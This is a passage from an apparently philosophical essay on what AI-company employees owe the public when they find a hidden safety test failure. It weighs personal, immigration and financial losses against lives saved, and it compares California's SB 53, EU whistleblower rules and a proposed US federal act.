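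H-1B workers change jobs more often than their legal position might suggest. Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie (2019) found that people on temporary work visas moved voluntarily at about the same rate as similar Americans. The rate jumped when they received permanent residence, which suggests that waiting for a green card keeps some people in their jobs. But people who move voluntarily can secure a new job before leaving the old one, whereas Chen would have to find one quickly after his employer dismissed him, possibly with every company in the industry knowing why.

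No published study appears to compare how often visa holders and citizens blow the whistle. The closest evidence is about much lower-paid workers. Amanda Grittner and Matthew Johnson found that when US counties joined a programme linking local police to immigration enforcement, workplaces with many Hispanic workers made fewer complaints to safety regulators, and injuries there rose. Engineers with lawful visas and $600,000 in equity are in a much stronger position, but the study makes it plausible that fear of deportation can stop people from reporting danger.

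### Losing a home and losing money

Suppose an engineer on a visa shares custody of her daughter with an American ex-husband. If she has to leave the country, she may see her daughter only during the holidays, and no payment will give them back the time they lose.

A threat to an employee's visa isn't automatically worse than a threat to their money. Chen's family could leave together, good engineers are also in demand in London and Toronto, and $600,000 would pay for a comfortable move. His loss would be serious, but he might rebuild his life faster than an American colleague who lost all her savings at 60.

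Losing the right to stay is far worse when the employee's home country is unsafe. A gay engineer from a country that imprisons gay men, or one who has criticised his government online, could be imprisoned if he went back. He could apply for asylum, normally within a year of arriving but later if he had lawful status until recently. But his claim might fail. If he faces a real risk of prison or death, even Singer's stronger principle doesn't clearly require him to make a public statement that would probably achieve nothing, because his possible loss is comparable to that of each person he might save.

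### What long residence adds

In *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013), the political theorist Joseph Carens argues that people become members of a society by living in it, whatever their legal status. One of his examples is Marguerite Grimmond, who had lived in Scotland since early childhood without becoming a British citizen. Almost anyone can see that Scotland was her home, but when she returned from a holiday at the age of 80, immigration officials told her to leave the country.

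Carens thinks migrants' claims to stay grow with time. Writing about unauthorised migrants, he suggests that five years of settled residence should normally be enough for a right to stay, and that a year or two is probably not. He accepts that a state may admit workers for a short period, but not that it can keep renewing their visas for years while treating them as visitors. If Chen has lived in California for seven years and his child arrived as a baby, both have a strong claim to stay.

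One objection is that Chen agreed to a temporary visa. Carens would reply that the agreement doesn't undo the ties Chen has formed since, and that his child never agreed to anything. Valeria Ottonelli and Tiziana Torresi raise a different difficulty, which is that some migrants plan to earn money abroad and then go home. An engineer who always meant to return to Bangalore next year loses much less by leaving than Chen does.

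Carens's argument is about what the state owes Chen, so it doesn't show that Chen owes strangers any less. But it does mean his loss should count in full. Unlike Ana's gains from the hidden test, Chen's place in his community is something he has built up over years and has a moral claim to keep, even where the law lets someone take it away.

### Losses that fall on his family

In the earlier example with a multiplier of 50, Chen could refuse to warn if his family's losses counted as his own, but not if they counted like a stranger's. Neither seems right. He owes his child more than he owes a stranger, but a permission to favour himself doesn't explain this well.

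We could instead give his family's losses a separate weight, to reflect his duties to them. His own 4 lost years offset 200 of the 300 years' worth of good his warning would do. That leaves 100, so he may refuse only if each of the 6 years his family loses counts for more than about 17 years of strangers' lives. Many parents would accept a figure that high for a small child, but fewer would apply it to an adult who could decide for herself.

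Chen should therefore ask his wife whether she accepts the losses she would bear. He can tell her, without revealing the test result, that he might lose his job if he reports a problem. If 3 of the 6 years are hers and she accepts them, so that they count only once, he could refuse only if the weight on his child's losses exceeded 32. If she objects, he has a better reason to look for a safer way to warn, but not a conclusive one, because the people the model endangers haven't agreed to their losses either.

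Chen's child can't agree to the move. But Chen has already taken the child across the world once for a better job, and few people would say he did wrong. If a parent may uproot a child for a higher salary, he may surely do it to prevent many deaths. Parents may ask a child to change schools for a stranger's sake, but not to give up needed medical treatment, such as dialysis, that the family couldn't get elsewhere.

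### What Chen owes

Chen still has some duty to warn, because some useful forms of warning don't put his family's home at serious risk. He might have no such duty if every useful form did.

Others would say he owes the same public statement as Ana and has only an excuse for not making it. That seems too harsh if she could make it at much less risk. He hasn't obviously done anything wrong by protecting his child's home when Ana, a citizen with $20 million, is free to speak. "Excuse" fits better if he was too frightened to make even a confidential report.

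Chen most plausibly owes a safer form of warning. He could ask a lawyer how to reach a regulator without identifying himself, or privately confirm Ana's account so that she isn't relying on her word alone. He should choose the lawyer with care, because the one who handles his visa probably also represents the company and may have to tell it what he says.

If Chen gives the evidence to Ana and she does nothing, the public is no safer, so he should agree with her on a date by which she will act and check that she has. If she hasn't, he should make a confidential report himself. If that also fails and the danger is serious enough, he may have to take on more of the risk, though a real prospect of persecution in his home country could still justify going no further.

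### What Ana and Ben owe because of Chen

Chen's situation leaves Ana and Ben with more to do. But even on Liam Murphy's view of fair shares, Ana can't complain that she is doing Chen's part, because if he has no duty to go public, only she and Ben had to share the public statement in the first place.

Chen can help Ana and Ben, at little risk to himself, by telling them privately that he won't speak publicly. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma, the chance that nobody speaks was 4 percent with two witnesses. That figure applies to Ana and Ben only if they know Chen won't speak. If they wrongly count on him and act as though there were three witnesses, the chance that nobody speaks rises to 20 percent.

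Ana should also avoid exposing him. Before she gives a journalist the test report, she should check that it doesn't carry his name or come from a copy that only he opened. If the company traces the leak to him, his family will bear the loss she volunteered to take on.

However, expecting less of visa holders could demean them. It might suggest that they are guests who needn't concern themselves with the safety of the people around them, whereas Carens argues that they belong. It could also give companies a bad incentive. A manager who thinks engineers on visas won't warn anyone might prefer them for work he wants to keep secret, while one who pities them might keep them out of important safety decisions.

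The remedy is to base the expectation on what a person would lose rather than on her immigration status. A citizen whose disabled son depends on her company health insurance may have as good a reason as Chen to avoid a public statement, while a visa holder with three job offers and a secure final application may have hardly any. Employees who are excused from speaking publicly may still choose to do so. Google's employees' union has campaigned for more protection for H-1B staff. Its leader, the software engineer Parul Koul, told Allyn that the need had become more urgent, but she didn't suggest that those workers should leave the campaigning to others. Ana should likewise ask Chen what he is willing to do, instead of leaving him out of the conversation to protect him.

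## Lowering the cost of warning, and who should pay it

Chen can do part of his duty by privately confirming Ana's account, because a duty to warn doesn't always require the most dangerous form of warning. Ana also has several ways to warn, and she would lose far more by some than by others. Her losses would also depend partly on the law and on whether anyone would compensate her.

### Choosing a route

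Ana's managers have ignored the internal reports. She could still write to the board, tip off a journalist anonymously, report to California's Attorney General under her own name, or make a public statement. Suppose the company would certainly cancel her shares if she went public. She would then lose $13.5 million, not counting the $5.5 million that depends on the test staying hidden. The other routes put the same shares at less risk. The figures below are invented, and each life is again valued at $10 million.

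| Route | Ana's expected loss | Lives saved on average | Value of those lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the board | $0.7 million | 2 | $20 million |
| Anonymous tip to a journalist | $2.7 million | 4 | $40 million |
| Named report to the Attorney General | $4.05 million | 10 | $100 million |
| Public statement | $13.5 million | 20 | $200 million |

Suppose M is 14, so that Ana may count her own losses 14 times over. She may not stay silent, because the report to the Attorney General is worth $100 million and would cost her $4.05 million, which counts as only about $57 million. The $13.5 million she would lose by going public doesn't excuse her silence, just as being unable to swim doesn't excuse someone with a rope from helping a drowning man.

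But she doesn't have to go public either. Compared with the report, a public statement would do another $100 million worth of good but lose her another $9.45 million, and 14 × $9.45 million is $132 million. If we compared the public statement only with silence, we would wrongly conclude that she has to make it, because $200 million is more than 14 × $13.5 million, or $189 million. That comparison ignores the report, which would do half the good for less than a third of the loss.

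She may rely on the report only while it might still work. If the Attorney General's office tells her on Wednesday that it can't act before Friday's release, she can either make a public statement or let the release go ahead. Given these numbers, she would have to go public.

There is little evidence about how well each route works. Half of the 30 notable whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker first reported inside their organisations, but at least 83 percent made their last report to an outsider. That suggests internal reports often fail, though people whose internal reports quietly fix a problem are unlikely to become notable enough to be in the sample. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it.

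Reporting to a regulator is useful only if the regulator can act. The Institute for Law & AI warns that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee who is worried about a lawful release may therefore achieve much less with a confidential report than Ana, whose managers may have broken the law by hiding the test.

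### The most effective warning for the same loss

Suppose Ana goes public even though she doesn't have to. She could write that her company is reckless, or she could name the model and describe the failed test. If she would lose her shares either way, must she choose the more useful statement?

The philosopher Joe Horton raised a similar question in "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017). Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, sacrifice your arms to save one, or sacrifice your arms to save both. Doing nothing seems permissible, because losing your arms is terrible. Saving only one seems wrong, because you could save the other without sacrificing anything more. But if both judgments are right, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither child rather than save one, which is absurd.

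Horton's solution is that if you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't use that loss as a reason not to save both. You therefore ought to save both, and if you aren't going to, you ought to save one.

*All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) points out two difficulties with Horton's view. The view implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice to help others goes beyond duty, because anyone who makes the sacrifice was willing to make it and was therefore required to. It also seems to require less of selfish people. If two people keep their arms instead of helping others, and only one of them was willing to make the sacrifice, only that person has done wrong.

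Pummer instead denies that if doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong, you ought to do nothing rather than save one. In his example, you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. A second button would do the same and also save another child's foot. Pressing the first button is wrong, since the second is better and no worse for you. But it would be ridiculous to say that if you aren't going to save the foot, you must let the hundred children die. Pummer concludes that you may then either save the hundred or do nothing.

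Horton and Pummer would both say that Ana should describe the test if she would lose nothing more by doing so. They defend a similar claim about charity in *Effective altruism for everyone* (2017), that people who are going to give should give where their gift does the most good. But they disagree about an employee who is willing to speak and hasn't yet done so. Pummer's view is more plausible here, because an employee shouldn't lose her permission to keep her home just because she is brave enough to consider giving it up.

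A precise statement is usually riskier than a vague one, because it reveals confidential facts and the company may sue. Ana then has to ask whether the extra good a precise statement would do justifies her extra loss. The complaint that Jacob Coxon published no documents would be fair only if he had useful ones and could have published them without losing much more. Even then, it wouldn't follow that he should have said nothing.

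### Losses that the company threatens

Two doctors each need to drive to a village to warn people that their well is poisoned. One will wreck her car on a flooded road. The other will lose hers because the factory owner who poisoned the well has promised to burn it if she goes. If the cars are equally valuable, the villagers can't reasonably require more of the second doctor just because she would lose her car to arson rather than a flood.

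If threatened losses count in full, though, a company can weaken its employees' duties by threatening them more severely. With M at 14, an employee who would lose $5 million has to give a warning worth $100 million, which is more than 14 × $5 million, or $70 million. If the company doubles the threatened loss, the threshold rises to $140 million and she no longer has to give the warning. It seems wrong that the people creating a danger can decide whether anyone has to reveal it.

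The same worry is a good reason to ignore bribes when working out what an employee would lose by warning. But an employee who turns down a bribe is no worse off than if nobody had offered it, while a company that carries out a threat takes something she already had. If we ignored the threat, she would have to bear the consequences of the company's cruelty. It is fairer to count the loss and hold the company responsible for her silence as well as for the danger.

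Threats differ from floods in that the people who make them can back down. OpenAI, for example, dropped its threat to cancel vested equity within a day of the threat becoming public. An employee should therefore multiply a threatened loss by the chance that the company would carry out the threat. If employees reliably spoke up despite threats, companies would have less reason to make them. This gives Ana some reason to defy a threat, but not a strong one, because her example alone won't change how companies behave.

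### Who should pay afterwards

A woman who jumps into a canal to save a child may have to ruin her phone, but that doesn't mean she should have to pay for a new one. Similarly, Ana may have to risk her shares this week even if someone else ought to compensate her later.

If the company cancels an employee's shares to punish her for giving a warning, it should pay first, because it took them wrongfully. But the company may go bankrupt or win in court, and some losses, such as the months she spends helping investigators, involve no clear wrong. In these cases, there is a good argument for sharing the loss among the people she protected.

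Maritime law has long had a similar principle, called general average. If a captain throws cargo overboard to save a ship in a storm, everyone whose property survives helps pay for what was lost. Suppose the ship and its cargo are worth $10 million and the captain throws away $1 million of silk. Each owner, including the silk merchant, then bears a tenth of the value of their own property, because it was only luck that the merchant's crates were nearest the rail. It is also largely luck that Ana saw the hidden test. Her $13.5 million, divided among some 340 million Americans, would come to about 4 cents each.

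It can be fair for the public to pay for Ana's warning even though they never asked for it. People already pay taxes for a fire service they may never call, and a warning can't be limited to those who agree to pay. Paying for a false alarm is harder to justify because it protects nobody. Public money should still cover reasonable mistakes, because everyone is safer if engineers report strong evidence without having to be certain.

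The public wouldn't owe Ana the $5.5 million of share value that existed only because the test was secret. She also can't withhold her warning until somebody promises to pay, just as a swimmer can't haggle with a drowning man's family before rescuing him. But if she can expect compensation, her expected loss is smaller, and her silence is harder to justify.

### What the law protects

California's *SB 53* took effect in January 2026. The European Union's general Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, since 2 August 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) explains that people can also send these reports anonymously to the EU's AI Office through an online tool. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would create the first federal protection written for AI workers.

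| | SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | All employees for violations of law; only certain safety staff for other dangers; no contractors | Staff, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and others who learn of a violation through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Which dangers | Violations of law, and some risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | Violations of the AI Act | Federal violations involving AI, security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
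| Public disclosure | Not protected | Protected in some circumstances | Not protected |
| Lost equity | Not mentioned, though a court can award damages | Each country must provide full compensation under its own law | Not mentioned, though double back pay and damages might cover it |

If Ana's company has falsely told the public that its model poses no catastrophic risk, SB 53 protects even the accountant if she reports this to the Attorney General. If the company has broken no law, protection depends on who counts as safety staff, which is less clear and which a court may have to decide. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the category could include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team.

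Whether an employee is legally protected also depends on the kind of danger. Under SB 53, a model that might launch a cyberattack on its own can count as a catastrophic risk, but one that would launch the attack on a criminal's orders can't, however much damage it caused. An employee who discovered the second kind of danger might be protected only if the company had also violated its published safety framework or some other law.

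The San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes how amendments in early September 2025 narrowed the bill, which had originally covered contractors and board members. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the narrower version because companies feared that too many people might reveal trade secrets. That worry is reasonable for statements to the press, but it is a weak reason to deny protection to contractors who report confidentially to the Attorney General.

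SB 53 left the fine for retaliation at up to $10,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit is a better deterrent because, if an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

The EU rules give the most protection to someone who goes public. The directive protects her if she has already reported to the authorities and they haven't acted in time, or if she has good reason to believe there is an imminent danger to the public. But it applies through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably do little for an engineer fired in California by a Californian company. It also requires a suspected violation rather than just a danger.

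The proposed US Act would cover dangers that break no law. But it protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, and Gitau and colleagues object that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. Ana could easily prove both because her managers hid the result, but an engineer whose managers had studied the result and honestly disagreed with her might not be able to. The Act would also not protect researchers at outside testing organisations if the AI company didn't pay them.

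The Act doesn't mention equity, which could matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 in salary and $250,000 in shares each year, and a court reinstates her a year after the company fired her. Double back pay would be $600,000 if it covered only her salary and $1.1 million if it included the shares. Gitau and colleagues want the Act to include shares explicitly. They think the current wording would probably let her reclaim vested shares, but they point out that a California court recently held that stock options aren't wages.

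The Act would also make secrecy agreements unenforceable against protected reports, but an employee who doesn't know this may still keep quiet. Sayidali and colleagues recommend copying a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule under which a company can be punished merely for imposing an agreement that discourages people from reporting to the SEC. One company paid an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues also want to protect public statements when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent, and to add immigration protection.

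Neither the Act nor a related amendment to the annual defence bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The U.S. Senate referred the Act to a committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate's armed services committee reported its version of that bill on 11 June (Association of Old Crows, *Senate Moves FY 2027 NDAA Forward Amid Larger Uncertainty*, 2026). In early November, industry groups were still asking Congress to add other measures to the bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). If neither proposal passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

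### Rewards

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects because of their information. Bullock and Arnold report that it has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, possibly with higher percentages because AI whistleblowers may be giving up well-paid careers.

A reward set as a percentage of the penalty is worth little if the penalty is small. SB 53 caps most penalties at $1 million per violation, and 30 percent of that is $300,000. The penalty would have to be $45 million for the same percentage to replace Ana's $13.5 million. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law would also get no reward, because there is no penalty to share.

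Most people who send tips to the SEC get no award. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people, or roughly one for every 530 tips. The awards were mostly for earlier tips, so this isn't an exact success rate, but an employee would be unwise to plan her finances around an award.

Critics worry that rewards attract poor reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm as long as officials don't act on them. But even if officials don't act on false reports, they may spend so long reading them that they miss a true one. Beri and Baker report that the SEC had only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips, or 500 to 830 tips per person each year. Delay matters more for AI, because investigators can recover money months after a fraud but can't undo the release of a dangerous model. An AI scheme would therefore need enough technical staff to read urgent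 reports within days.

Money may also taint people's motives. Beri and Baker found moral motives in at least 87 percent of their cases, but few of those whistleblowers could have claimed a reward, so the figure is weak evidence about people who can. Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed drug company insiders who did stand to gain money, and they still gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. However, people who have received millions may not judge their own motives reliably. Experiments on whether payment weakens moral motivation have given conflicting results.

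A greedy motive doesn't make a genuine document false. If Ana sends a regulator the test report for a reward, the model is just as dangerous as if she had sent it out of concern for the public. Motive matters more when people have to take someone's word. A large reward, for example, would have made Kokotajlo's sacrifice weaker evidence of his sincerity.

Rewards can also encourage people to delay reporting. If payment depends on a penalty, an engineer who sees that her company is about to break the law earns nothing by reporting in time to stop it. A reward scheme for AI lab employees should therefore pay for reports that prevent a violation, perhaps with a fixed sum.

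### Defence funds, repayment and company policies

Much smaller sums can help if they arrive quickly. Under the proposed US Act, an employee would have to complain to the Labor Department first and could go to court only if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. Ben can't pay his rent with money he might win two years from now, so a lawyer and six months' living expenses would protect him more than a right to double back pay. AIWI offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers and helps them find lawyers, some of whom work for free.

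After Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, some people suggested that donors should repay half of what whistleblowers lose. Giving up the other half would still show that a whistleblower is serious, and the smaller loss might persuade others to speak. But repaying half of Ana's $13.5 million would cost $6.75 million, enough to give $100,000 each to 67 people like Ben. Donors would do better to cover the first few hundred thousand dollars of each person's loss in full, because that money keeps people in their homes. They should also pay only for reasonable warnings, or they would encourage careless ones.

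AI companies could reduce the danger to employees who warn more cheaply than donors could, because the companies create much of it. The Information reports that OpenAI has updated its policy for handling whistleblowers' complaints, after Anthropic took similar steps. When AIWI ran a campaign in 2025 asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have also lobbied against laws that contain whistleblower protections, though Anthropic publicly supported SB 53.

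A published policy tells employees where to report and lets outsiders hold the company to its promises. It helps Ana less, because her managers have already ignored the internal reports. She would gain more from a clause in her share agreement that bars the company from cancelling her vested shares, or shutting her out of a share sale, because she reported a danger. The company would need her consent to change that clause, but not to change a policy.

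### When protection makes a warning obligatory

The $4.05 million that Ana expects to lose by reporting to the Attorney General is based on her having some legal protection. If there is a 60 percent chance that the company finds out and cancels her $13.5 million in shares, and a 50 percent chance that a court then makes it return them, her expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 × $13.5 million. The table shows how her expected loss changes with more or less protection. These chances are invented too.

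| Protection | Chance of losing the shares | Chance a court returns them | Expected loss | Loss × 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% | $8.1 million | $113 million |
| Right to sue | 60% | 50% | $4.05 million | $57 million |
| Right to sue, and a fund that repays half of any final loss | 60% | 50% | $2.03 million | $28 million |
| Stronger law that covers equity, with heavy fines | 20% | 80% | $0.54 million | $8 million |

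Her report is worth $100 million. Without protection she is allowed to keep quiet, but once she can sue she has to report. The danger and the evidence are the same in both cases, so better protection alone creates the duty. If the stronger law also covered public statements and cut her expected loss from making one to $1.5 million, she would have to go public too.

A law meant to help Ana also gives her a new obligation. She was permitted to stay silent only because she would have lost so much by speaking. Now she expects to lose less, so she no longer has that excuse.

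However, an average loss can obscure the risk of a disastrous one. With only a right to sue, Ana still has a 30 percent chance of permanently losing all $13.5 million. She could bear that loss because she would have $1 million left. If Chen faced a 30 percent chance of losing everything, the average would understate his risk, because the 70 percent chance of a good outcome wouldn't help him pay for a move abroad if he lost. For someone like him, protection should first rule out the worst result. No court can restore missed career opportunities or the years spent on a lawsuit, so those losses still count in full.

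Protection changes what an employee must do only if she can reasonably be expected to know about it. Luskin (2025) notes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53 requires companies to post employees' rights in the workplace. If Ana has walked past that notice every morning, she can't justify her silence by citing the $8.1 million she would have expected to lose without the law. She should at least spend an hour with an independent lawyer to find out how much she would risk with the law in place.
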